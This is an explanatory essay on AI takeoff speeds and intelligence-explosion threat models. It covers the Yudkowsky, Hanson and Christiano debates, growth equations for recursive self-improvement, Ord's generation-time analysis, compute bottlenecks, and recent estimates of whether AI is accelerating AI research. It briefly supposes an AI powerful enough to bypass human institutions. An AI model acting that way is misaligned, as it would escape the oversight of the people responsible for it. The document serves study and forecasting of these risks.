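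Good also compares the machine with any one person, but thousands of people help design today's AI systems. A machine slightly better than the best of them would start out as one more researcher. The usual answer is that developers can copy software, so one such machine could soon become a million. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* points out that people can copy any software. A new audio player can spread to every computer, but it replaces one that was only slightly worse. Copying can make an existing jump bigger, but it is hard to see how it could create one.

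### Returns on reinvested thinking

Yudkowsky's central question is how much improvement a given amount of thinking produces, and how much more thinking that improvement makes possible. He illustrates it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in the pile of uranium and graphite led, on average, to 1.0006 new ones. A burst of neutrons dies away if that average is below 1 and keeps growing if it is above 1. The number of neutrons in Fermi's pile doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down.

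The neutron count grew that slowly only because uranium releases a small share of its neutrons after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had reached a factor of 1.0006, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. So the same return per round can produce very different growth rates, depending on how long a round takes.

Yudkowsky says the reactor is an illustration, not an argument by analogy, and sketches three possibilities for AI. In the "fizzle", returns shrink so quickly that reinvesting them is pointless. If returns are logarithmic, a million units of thinking might produce six units of improvement, and adding those six to the million raises the return only to 6.000003. In the "combustion", AI behaves like the world economy, where reinvestment has produced roughly exponential growth for decades. AI's growth then speeds up gradually as AI takes on more of the work.

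Yudkowsky defends the idea of an "explosion", in which an AI improves its own brain and uses the improved brain to make further improvements. Scientists have made discoveries that led to more discoveries, but always with the same kind of brain. An AI could give itself a larger, faster or better-designed one, and some of those changes would need no new chip factories. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines the case where this feedback loop runs on a fixed amount of hardware, and warns that dangerous capabilities might then emerge very suddenly.

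AI Impacts objects that positive feedback loops are common and very rarely move fast or far enough to dominate everything else. The existence of a loop is therefore weak evidence of an explosion unless there is also reason to think that this loop is unusually strong.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) turns the question into a ratio:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

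Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how much effort each improvement takes. Suppose researchers supply 100 units of effort a year and each point of intelligence takes 10 units, so the system gains 10 points a year. If the system becomes able to add 900 units a year of its own, it gains 100 points a year. But if each point now takes 100 units instead of 10, it still gains only 10 points a year.

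As an AI system contributed more to its own improvement, progress would speed up, but not necessarily in a single jump. A jump is more likely to come from a collapse in recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the system. Bostrom imagines a system that lacks a single insight and leaps from below human level to far above it when somebody supplies that insight. A jump could also come from what CeSIA calls a hardware overhang, in which powerful computers already exist and only the software to exploit them is missing.

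AI Impacts replies that if extra hardware produced disproportionately large gains, developers would already be using enormous amounts of it. This describes the present fairly well, since the compute used in frontier training runs has been growing about fivefold a year. A jump caused by finding a missing insight is harder to rule out, because nobody can measure in advance how hard a system will be to improve (its "recalcitrance").

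### From apes to humans

Yudkowsky's main evidence that returns don't shrink too quickly comes from evolution. Natural selection worked on our ancestors at a roughly constant rate, and later gains in intelligence don't seem to have taken exponentially longer than earlier ones. Human brains have only about four times the volume of chimpanzee brains, yet humans can do things far beyond chimpanzees' abilities, such as travel to the Moon. Yudkowsky suspects that most of this difference comes from better mental algorithms. If a small change in design made that much difference in human evolution, one might do the same in AI.

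The argument assumes that AI research resembles evolution in the ways that matter. Christiano (2018) rejects this assumption in *Takeoff speeds*. Evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not for the ability to build rockets. A process can make steady progress on what it selects for while other traits change abruptly. AI developers do select for usefulness, so Christiano expects usefulness to rise much more steadily. On this view, chimpanzees are useless to us because evolution did not select them for usefulness. AI Impacts adds that, with the right selection, an animal with a chimpanzee-sized brain might have been slightly less capable than a human.

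AI Impacts suggests another reply, which is that the gap may owe less to individual intelligence than to language, which lets groups build on one another's discoveries. If so, AI can't make part of that jump again, because language models already learn from an enormous amount of human writing.

In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), *Comments on "Takeoff Speeds"*, a transcript of their discussion, Yudkowsky answers Christiano with an argument from human evolution. He argues that, whatever evolution was selecting for, it happened to produce brains that developed for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals but could also build nuclear plants. He concludes that there must be designs that give a system abilities in many fields at once, and that these can be similar to designs that don't.

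This seems right, but it shows only that such a leap is possible. Developers might find the leap late, after years of selling weaker systems, or they may already have made part of it. Ten thousand years is a very short time in evolution, and Yudkowsky takes the equivalent in AI research to be a month or even an hour, but nobody has a reliable way to convert between the two timescales.

### One team or thousands of contributors

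A jump matters more if one group can make it alone. The economist Robin Hanson argued against that possibility in a 2008 blog debate, published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He imagines a company called UberTool that has found a set of tools that are good for improving one another. It plans to keep improving them in secret until it can take over most of the world's industries. Few investors would believe the plan could work, and Hanson asks why a small team with a self-improving AI should be more credible.

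The nearest real example to a sudden jump is the work of Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext, years ahead of everyone else. But the team never became radically more productive, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson argues that this is because a useful tool requires thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and those usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

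Yudkowsky replies that Engelbart's loop left out the most important part, because better software didn't change the brains of the people who used it. An AI that can rewrite its own code, he argues, can change the part that does the improving. Hanson counters that being able to change your own design doesn't mean you know how to improve it. He adds that if changes to the thinker matter most, as Yudkowsky's theory holds, the arrival of humans should have raised growth far more than farming or industry did, but Hanson finds the three increases similar in size.

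Hanson extrapolated from those earlier transitions and estimated that the next one would take a few years at most, after which the economy would double every week to month. But he doubts that one project would leave everyone else behind. Yudkowsky distrusts the extrapolation because people pick different precedents and get different answers. For example, one person compares the future to the steady improvement of computer chips, and another compares it to past prophecies of a new world, all of which failed.

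Events since 2008 partly support both Yudkowsky and Hanson. Training on text gave language models a wide range of skills at once, and Yudkowsky counts GPT-3 as evidence against Hanson's picture of many separate tools. But the leading models come from large organisations, and two rivals are roughly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. That fits Hanson's expectation that competitors copy and learn from one another.

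### The slightly worse version

Christiano expects smooth progress because he thinks someone will probably build a slightly worse AI before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent one, and the slightly worse AI would transform the world almost as much. Incredibly intelligent AI would then arrive in a world that weaker AI had already changed radically.

The argument against a sudden jump is partly financial. Suppose someone can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, an investor could have raised half as much to train an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, and would have made huge profits in the meantime.

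Yudkowsky accepts that a precursor will exist in some sense, but denies that it must have much impact. An hour before Fermi's pile became self-sustaining, it was almost self-sustaining but useless as a source of power. He knows of no cryptocurrency that had 95% of Bitcoin's ideas a year earlier and handled 10% as many transactions. Regulation can also limit a precursor's impact. If an AI designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day, patients hardly benefit, because testing and approval take almost all of the time. Yudkowsky therefore expects the economy to grow much as usual until an AI is powerful enough to bypass human institutions altogether.

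Christiano thinks leaps like Bitcoin's happen mainly in fields where few people have invested much. Individual programmers wrote the best programs for the board game Go before a large team at DeepMind took over, and he estimates that even that jump amounted to only a few years of progress. He says that the more people have searched a field, the more work it will probably take to do much better. He also says he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if total spending on AI research rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

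Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree most sharply about self-improvement. Christiano argues that before any AI could improve itself explosively in a day, a system built years earlier would have done so in a month. Yudkowsky replies that feedback loops don't behave like this near their threshold, because multiplication factors of 0.999 and 1.001 lead to completely different outcomes.

The arithmetic partly supports both sides. If each improvement leads to 0.999 further improvements in the next round, the total from one initial improvement approaches 1,000. With a factor of 1.001, it grows without limit. But after the first 1,000 rounds the totals are only about 630 and 1,720, so crossing the threshold of 1 makes little difference at first. Those 1,000 rounds last 19 years if each takes a week, which gives people time to notice, but only 17 hours if each takes a minute.

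### The last bottleneck

A steep rise could also come from steady automation. Suppose AI does a share f of the work in a research project, and people do the rest at their usual speed. Even if AI does its share instantly, the project still takes 1 − f of the original time, so the speed-up is at most 1/(1 − f), a limit known as Amdahl's law.

| Share automated | Speed-up if AI is instant | Speed-up if AI is 20 times as fast as people |
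|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.9 |
| 90% | 10 | 6.9 |
| 99% | 100 | 17 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 19.6 |
| 100% | no limit | 20 |

In the middle column, going from 0% to 90% automation makes research ten times faster, and going from 90% to 99% makes it ten times faster again. The work still done by humans limits the overall speed until all of it is automated. If the automated share rose by ten percentage points a year, research would be only twice as fast after five years and ten times as fast after nine, and in the tenth year the speed-up would have no limit, even though each year's advance was the same size.

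Much of the apparent jump comes from assuming that AI works instantly. If AI is instead 20 times as fast as people, automating the final 1% of the work raises the speed-up only from 17 to 20. Whether growth is sudden also depends on how automation proceeds. If the human share of the work halves every year, the limit in the middle column doubles every year, which is rapid but steady growth.

The formula also assumes that people keep doing their share until a machine can do it equally well. Christiano expects them to leave earlier. Suppose a laboratory's AI finishes its work in a day and then waits three months for a human review that makes the result slightly better. The laboratory will probably start skipping reviews long before AI can review the work as well as people do. By the time people leave entirely, they will be adding only modest improvements, so their departure won't cause a sudden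 speedup.

The economists Jones and Tonetti reach a related conclusion about firms. When automation is continuous, a firm switches a task from workers to machines once both cost the same, so the switch adds nothing to productivity. This wouldn't hold if something other than cost had kept workers on the task. Christiano himself considers a sudden takeoff very likely if people are unwilling or unable to use AI for AI research and then one day become willing.

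A related argument is that uneven skills could cause a jump. By the time a self-driving car is safe enough in every situation to replace a driver, it might be far better than people at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety would jump when such cars became common. Similarly, by the time an AI matches researchers at their hardest task, it may be far ahead of them at everything else. AI Impacts answers that new technology usually assists people before it replaces them, so people benefit from its strongest skills earlier. For example, a car that can't drive itself can still warn its driver about a cyclist.

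It is uncertain how far such workarounds can go in research. *Weak point in most important century full automation*, part of a series arguing that AI could bring explosive scientific progress, concedes that it hasn't thoroughly shown that human bottlenecks wouldn't impede that progress.

AI progress could be alarmingly fast even without a jump. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* reviews a 2023 model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which progress is continuous. In the model, AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Significantly superhuman systems follow within another year.

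### What smooth progress so far can tell us

By the measures in earlier sections, progress in AI has been fairly smooth, which is roughly what Christiano predicted in 2021. He expected poor coding assistants to be followed by slightly better ones, and AI to pass gradually through the human range on many tasks. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if coding assistants stagnated for five years, or if they took a massive leap within two. Christiano complained that someone who makes so few predictions about the period before a jump can't later claim that events proved him right.

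Many people who expect a jump reply that they only ever expected it once AI could do AI research unaided. The wiki page *Sudden emergence* uses Ben Garfinkel's term for a sudden jump from mostly inconsequential systems to an extremely capable one. It contrasts this with an "explosive aftermath", a jump that starts from an extremely capable system. Years of steadily more useful AI are strong evidence against a sudden emergence, but much weaker evidence against an explosive aftermath.

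Smooth progress so far is weaker evidence against a later explosion if the theory behind the explosion also predicts smooth progress, as a calculation with invented probabilities shows. Suppose you initially give a later explosion a 50% chance, and the probability of smooth progress up to now is 90% if no explosion is coming and 70% if one is. Seeing smooth progress then lowers the chance of an explosion only to 44%. If the theory had also predicted big jumps along the way, so that smooth progress had a probability of only 20%, the chance would drop to 18%. People who say that the record isn't evidence against their view are therefore admitting that their view predicted little about it.

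The two sides disagree about what happens next. If Christiano is right, AI that can do part of AI research should noticeably speed up the field before any system can do all of it. He describes a point at which AI has doubled the whole field's speed, with the next doubling taking perhaps six months and the one after that three. If Yudkowsky is right, the system that starts the intelligence explosion may be a prototype whose predecessors were of little use for AI research.

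Outsiders might see a jump in either case, because they see only the models that companies release. Christiano expects usefulness to rise smoothly, in steps whose size depends on arbitrary decisions about when to release. At the recent rate of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a company that released a model every two months would produce steps of about two points. If it released nothing for two years, the next step would be 28 points, more than the gap between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.2. If AI also tripled the speed of the company's research throughout those two years, the step would be 84 points, or six years of progress at the old rate.

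The company's own staff would have seen a steep but continuous rise, while its rivals and regulators would see a sudden jump. Ord warns in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that larger jumps between releases would take away society's chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems. Companies could reduce the surprise by publishing the scores of their unreleased models, but outsiders would still have no experience of using them.

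## When self-improvement would produce explosive growth

Better AI can speed up AI research, but research also gets harder as the easy improvements run out. Progress keeps accelerating only if the first effect is stronger. Economists and AI researchers use a simple growth equation to work out when that would happen:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is some measure of how good AI systems are at AI research, and dA/dt is the speed at which A rises. The constant k sets the pace, and the exponent r determines how the speed depends on A. Each time A doubles, the speed is multiplied by 2^r, so the next doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the last. With r = 0.5, each doubling takes 41% longer than the one before. With r = 1, every doubling takes the same time, which is exponential growth. With r = 1.5, each doubling takes 29% less time than the one before. In the table, A starts at 1 and k is 0.5 per year.

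| Year | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 3.9 | 3.9 | 7.0 | 1,600 |
| 4 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

In the last column, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Ord calls this singular growth, because A passes every finite level before a fixed date. He doubts that anyone in the field expects A to become infinite in reality. The equation may still describe growth accurately for a long time, until growth reaches a limit that the equation leaves out, just as an exponential curve describes bacteria until they fill the dish.

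### More researchers against harder ideas

The economist Charles Jones published a more detailed version in 1995, which helps to explain where the exponent comes from:

dA/dt = δL^λA^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. In work on AI, A is usually algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much compute to reach the same capability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. By 2026, better algorithms let developers match its text prediction with 1/700 of the training compute.

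The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. λ is usually lower, because people who work at the same time repeat one another's work and have to coordinate. If λ is 0.5, it takes four times as many researchers to make twice as much progress.

The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same team achieves half its initial percentage growth once A has quadrupled. With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − β. That is less than 1 whenever ideas get harder to find, so growth is slower than exponential.

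AI changes this because better software also means more researchers. If an AI system needs half as much compute to run, the same chips can run twice as many copies. The amount of AI labour is therefore L = CA, where C is the compute available for research. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δ(CA)^λA^(1−β) = δC^λA^(1+λ−β)

If C stays constant, this equation reduces to the first one, with r = 1 + λ − β, so growth is super-exponential when λ is greater than β. With λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers, which multiplies the percentage growth rate by 2^0.8, or 1.74. New ideas also become harder to find, which divides the rate by 2^0.5, or 1.41. Together, these effects raise the growth rate by 23%. If β were 1 instead, the rate would fall by 13%.

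Ord points out that this is really a model of a labour explosion, in which there are more and more AI researchers but none is more intelligent than the first. He treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. The formula L = CA also leaves out human researchers, although more complicated versions include them.

Some papers write r for the ratio λ/β instead of the exponent 1 + λ − β. Both conventions put the threshold for accelerating growth at 1, but they otherwise give different values. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, the exponent is 1.2 and the ratio is 1.4.

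### Estimates of the returns

Researchers can estimate λ/β from historical data, without waiting for AI to do the research. If growth is steady, the ratio is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. For example, if efficiency doubled three times while effort doubled twice, λ/β would be about 1.5.

Forethought collected estimates for several fields. All but the last come from Epoch AI.

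| Field | Estimate of λ/β |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under constraints) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Data efficiency in reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The image recognition figure is the most relevant to frontier AI, but it is very uncertain, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch measured effort by the number of researchers in the field. The last figure is even cruder. The median algorithm improved by 28% a year on large problems, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by about 7% a year.

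Forethought then used its judgement to raise these figures to a best guess of 1 to 4, allowing for improvements made after training and for new capabilities that efficiency doesn't capture. But all the historical progress took place while computing power was growing. For a world in which hardware stays fixed, Forethought lowered its guess to between 0.5 and 2, so the threshold of 1 lies well inside the range.

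Progress could be rapid on either side of the threshold. In Forethought's example, AI has just taken over all AI research and software doubles in the first month. If λ/β is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows, but software still improves about 30-fold in less than a year. If λ/β is 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and in the equation the software level reaches infinity within three months.

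Software is only one possible feedback loop. AI could also design better chips, and the money it earns could pay for more chip factories. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find that growth becomes explosive if the combined strength of the technological and economic loops overcomes diminishing returns, even if no single loop is strong enough by itself. In their simulation, based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

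Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* puts the chance that each feedback loop could sustain acceleration alone at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These are judgements about whether progress would keep accelerating, not how fast it would be. Chip production has the highest estimate, but it is a slow loop because it requires building factories.

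### Accelerating growth without a singularity

In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, any exponent above 1 produces a singularity, even 1.001. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of using a power of A. He replaces kA^r with an arbitrary function f(A), which gives the speed of progress at each level. The time that A takes to rise from its starting level A₀ to infinity is then:

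t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

Each small gain dA takes time dA/f(A), and the integral adds up these times. If the total is finite, growth is singular. For f(A) = A log A, the total is infinite even though the percentage growth rate keeps rising.

If A grows at a rate proportional to A log A, then in suitable units it squares every year. Starting from 10, it reaches 100 after one year, 10,000 after two and 100 million after three. Each tenfold increase takes less time than the last, but the times shrink roughly like 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and their sum grows without limit. If the growth rate is instead proportional to a power of A above 1, each tenfold increase takes a fixed fraction of the time of the one before. If that fraction is one half, for example, the times shrink like 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and their sum never exceeds 2.

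Growth of this kind could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of that number, because they learn a little from one another. Ord notes that the futurist Ray Kurzweil also preferred this form. Although Kurzweil is closely associated with the idea of a technological singularity, he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Ord concedes that A log A lies in a very narrow zone between exponential and singular growth, and that duplicated effort or harder ideas could easily push growth out of it. The zone becomes much wider once the model accounts for the time improvements take.

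### Generation time

In the equations so far, every tiny gain immediately helps to produce the next one. But real AI systems improve in rounds, because a company has to design and train a new model before that model can help with its successor. Ord calls the length of a round the "generation time".

If rounds of self-improvement have a fixed length, a singularity is impossible. For example, if f(A) = A² and A starts at 1, the continuous equation makes A infinite at the end of the first year. If the gains arrive only once a year, A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806. After ten years it has more than 200 digits, but it stays finite after any number of years.

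*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* contains a theorem about growth in rounds of varying length. Growth is singular if and only if two conditions hold:

- The lengths of all the rounds, added up for ever, come to a finite total.
- A rises past every finite level if the rounds continue for ever.

The proof is short. If the total length of the rounds is infinite, only finitely many fit before any given date, and finitely many finite gains can't add up to infinity. If A has a ceiling, even infinitely many rounds can't take it past that ceiling. If the total length is finite and A has no ceiling, all the rounds finish by a certain date, and A has passed every level by then.

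Exceeding one condition by a huge margin doesn't make up for failing the other. In one of Ord's examples, every round multiplies A by 2^A, and the nth round takes 1/n years. The total time has no limit, so there is no singularity. In another, the nth round adds only 1/n to A but takes 1/n^1.01 years, so the rounds get shorter slightly faster than in the first example. They add up to about 101 years, and A becomes infinite by then.

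In a simple example from 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI taking over the research that doubles computing speed every two years. After the first doubling, the AI researchers would run twice as fast, so the next doubling would take one year, and the one after that six months. The doublings would take 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years in total, at which point computing speed would be infinite.

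Now suppose that no round can take less than three months, however fast the researchers think, perhaps because a factory needs that long to produce a new chip.

| Doubling | Speed afterwards | Finished in year, no floor | Finished in year, three-month floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 3rd | 8 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 4th | 16 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 5th | 32 | 3.875 | 4 |
| 6th | 64 | 3.94 | 4.25 |
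| 9th | 512 | 3.99 | 5 |

The two versions are identical for the first 3.75 years. After that, the version with a floor doubles every three months, which is ordinary exponential growth at eight times the original pace. Its speed is 32 times the starting value after 4 years, when the version without a floor becomes infinitely fast, and 8,192 times the starting value after 6 years.

Ord thinks there is very likely a minimum time that each round of self-improvement must take. Some feedback loops in AI take only seconds, such as an agent rewriting its own harness, but they improve a small part of the system and would soon stop producing gains if the model stayed the same. Designing better pretraining takes months, and developing a new generation of chip-making machines can take decades.

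Forethought is more optimistic about shortening the rounds. If better algorithms made training 30 times as efficient, a company could use part of the gain to train a model ten times as large and the rest to cut a two-month training run to 20 days. Forethought concludes that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it. There could still be a floor on the length of a round, but rounds could shrink a great deal before reaching it. The disagreement matters less if AI becomes dangerously powerful while the rounds are still getting shorter.

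Ord finds it plausible that growth would go through four phases. It would start as an exponential at human speed, become super-exponential as AI shortens each round of improvement, settle into a much faster exponential, and finally level off near some ceiling. The ceiling could be far below perfect intelligence, for example because the training data contain too little information about some subjects. Ord adds that progress needn't accelerate continually to be dangerous, since a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade's worth of progress every year.

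### Why current data can't settle the question

After one year, the values in the three columns of the first table are 1.6, 1.6 and 1.8. Measures of AI capability are too noisy to distinguish values this close, even though the value in one column becomes infinite three years later.

Better measurements would help, but they couldn't settle whether growth will be singular, because that depends on f(A) at every level A will pass through, and researchers can observe only the levels reached so far. An exponent of 1.5 today could drop to 0.8 once A has risen a hundredfold, and an exponent of 0.8 could rise. Even a steadily increasing growth rate doesn't prove that growth will be singular. In Ord's example, a measure grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, growth would be super-exponential but never singular.

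Cunningham and colleagues describe one way a high exponent could mislead. AI may be very good at improving some algorithms but of little use for others. For example, training might consist of two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI might be able to improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient would make training as a whole 1.8 times as efficient, and no further improvement to it could take the total beyond 2. Researchers measuring the early gains might mistake this growth spurt for the start of an explosion.

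A measured exponent above 1 is still some evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 is some evidence against. Ord suggests also looking at how the exponent is changing and how much companies can shorten their rounds. He thinks it may be good policy to require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

### Computing power as a limit

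A million AIs doing AI research on a fixed number of chips would have plenty of ideas but not enough compute to test them. Experiments already use most of the compute in AI research. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute went into the final training runs of its models, and the rest went into experiments and other development.

How much this matters depends on how well thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If it is below 1, the scarcer input limits output however much there is of the other. The table shows how research output changes when labour increases but experimental compute doesn't, assuming the two are equally important at the start.

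| Increase in labour | Output if elasticity is 0.5 | Output if elasticity is 1 | Output if elasticity is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 times | 32 times | 266 times |
| Unlimited | 2 times | no limit | no limit |

If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 0.5, a thousand times as much labour barely doubles the pace of research, and the software loop soon stalls. Compute hardly limits research if the elasticity is 2. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. One difficulty is that nobody knows whether experiments must grow with the models. If a useful experiment must be nearly as large as a frontier training run, a fixed stock of chips allows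 fewer experiments each year as those runs grow.

Forethought gives several reasons to think that labour can replace a lot of compute. More efficient algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. AI researchers could also catch bugs before an experiment starts and stop it as soon as the result is clear. And small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. But such forecasts work best for properties that change smoothly with scale, and some skills seem to appear abruptly.

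Evidence also suggests that better algorithms depend on growing compute. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a 2025 study led by Hans Gundlach found that algorithmic progress in pretraining was about 2.5-fold a year at the scale of frontier models but only 1.5-fold a year at small scale. Some apparent progress in software may therefore come from discovering what works on larger computers, and that part would run out if compute stopped growing.

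The AI researcher Nathan Lambert is sceptical for broader reasons. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he accepts that AI models are becoming central to developing their successors, but he expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight. One reason is that agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test set, while the best human researchers make many ideas work together in one system. Another is that companies will keep people in charge of research budgets worth billions of dollars.

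Lambert mainly argues that running many agents in parallel has limited benefits, because copies of the same model tend to come up with similar solutions and somebody has to direct them. A researcher can get a lot out of three or four agents, but few people could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks for agents every day. He expects AIs that manage agents to have the same problem.

The effect on the growth equation depends on the kind of friction. If half the agents' work is wasted at every scale, progress is slower but the exponent stays the same, so the friction would only delay an explosion. If the wasted share grows with the number of agents, λ is low. With λ = 0.3 and β = 0.5, the exponent is 0.8 and growth is slower than exponential. Lambert's argument about similar solutions concerns this second, more serious kind of friction, but he doesn't estimate how large the effect is.

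### From productivity to progress

A company whose staff become four times as productive won't make progress four times as fast, because research needs compute as well as labour. Anthropic and an outside researcher have both tried to estimate how much a given productivity gain speeds up progress, with quite different results.

In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a safety report, Anthropic wrote that its technical staff estimated the model made them about four times as productive. Anthropic put the progress multiplier, the speed of AI progress relative to its speed without help from AI, below 2. It estimated that a multiplier of 2 would require a productivity gain roughly ten times larger, or about 40-fold. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated that a fourfold gain would give a multiplier of about 1.75.

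The simplest formula that links the two quantities is:

progress multiplier = (productivity gain)^α

Anthropic's figures imply that 40^α = 2, so α = ln 2/ln 40, or about 0.19. Greenblatt's imply that 4^α = 1.75, so α = ln 1.75/ln 4, or about 0.40.

| Productivity gain | Multiplier if α = 0.19 (Anthropic) | Multiplier if α = 0.40 (Greenblatt) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 4 times | 1.3 | 1.75 |
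| 10 times | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 40 times | 2.0 | 4.4 |

On Greenblatt's figures, a productivity gain of about 5.6-fold would double the pace of progress, rather than a 40-fold gain. Part of the difference may come from what the survey measured. Greenblatt has also suggested an exponent of 0.55 for a speed-up in everything that researchers do. This is consistent with the exponent behind the 5.6-fold figure if a reported fourfold gain amounts to an all-round speed-up of about 2.8-fold, which is plausible when people estimate their own productivity. Anthropic hasn't published enough of its calculation for outsiders to tell whose estimate is closer.

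The exponent α plays much the same role as λ when compute is fixed. If the two were equal, growth would accelerate only if β were below 0.19 on Anthropic's figures or below 0.40 on Greenblatt's. They aren't quite equal, because overall progress also includes gains from larger training runs, which more productive staff do little to speed up. The λ for software alone is probably somewhat higher.

Cunningham and colleagues directly estimate whether the loop is strong enough to sustain itself. In their data, research effort and algorithmic efficiency both roughly tripled each year, so doubling effort goes with doubling efficiency. Judging by how scores rise with training compute, doubling efficiency should add about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips, those 4.5 points must at least double research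 effort, which is an increase of about 15% per point.

The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. If productivity has risen fourfold since then, the gain is about 9% per point. Even this is probably too high, because the fourfold figure is the staff's own estimate and labour is only part of research effort. Greenblatt's multiplier of 1.75 would give about 3.5% per point.

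But the 15% threshold is also uncertain. It relies on a 2024 estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, while a 2026 estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI is tenfold. With tenfold growth and all other inputs unchanged, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and a gain of 9% per point would exceed it. But the other inputs have probably changed too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, so research effort may also be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would raise the threshold again. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining but appears to be getting stronger.

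A self-sustaining loop might also speed up only some abilities. The loop requires AI that is good at improving algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is more likely, at first, in work that a program can check, such as software and mathematics. How far the acceleration would spread depends on whether AI has one general ability or many separate ones. If there are many, the ECI could rise quickly while models remained unable to choose a good research question.

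## Whether AI is already speeding up AI progress

Progress on the main capability measures has sped up at least once since 2023. It is harder to tell whether AI caused any of the speedup, because companies also changed how they train models and bought far more chips over the same years.

### Public trends

In April 2026, Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, the set of unusual machine learning problems. It fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date, to the early part of each record. It then checked how well each curve predicted the next six months, and repeated both steps with more data.

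On the first three measures, two straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for all others. The line for reasoning models starts higher and is two to three times as steep. But some smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well on each measure, so a gradual speed-up remains possible.

Progress on WeirdML did not accelerate. Epoch suggests that this is because a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, conditions that developers haven't trained for. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change would be easy to miss. Still, the three measures that did show acceleration lean towards programming and mathematics, so progress on other kinds of work may have sped up less.

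In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that reasoning models were improving by 14 ECI points a year and other models by 6. In September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, the trend line for reasoning models was at 137.3 and the line for other models at about 132.6. That gap of almost five points equals about nine months of progress at the older, slower rate, so the change included a small jump as well as a faster rate of progress. The date of the change is uncertain. An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated the acceleration in ECI to April 2024, five months before OpenAI released o1-preview, and the acceleration in time horizons to October 2024.

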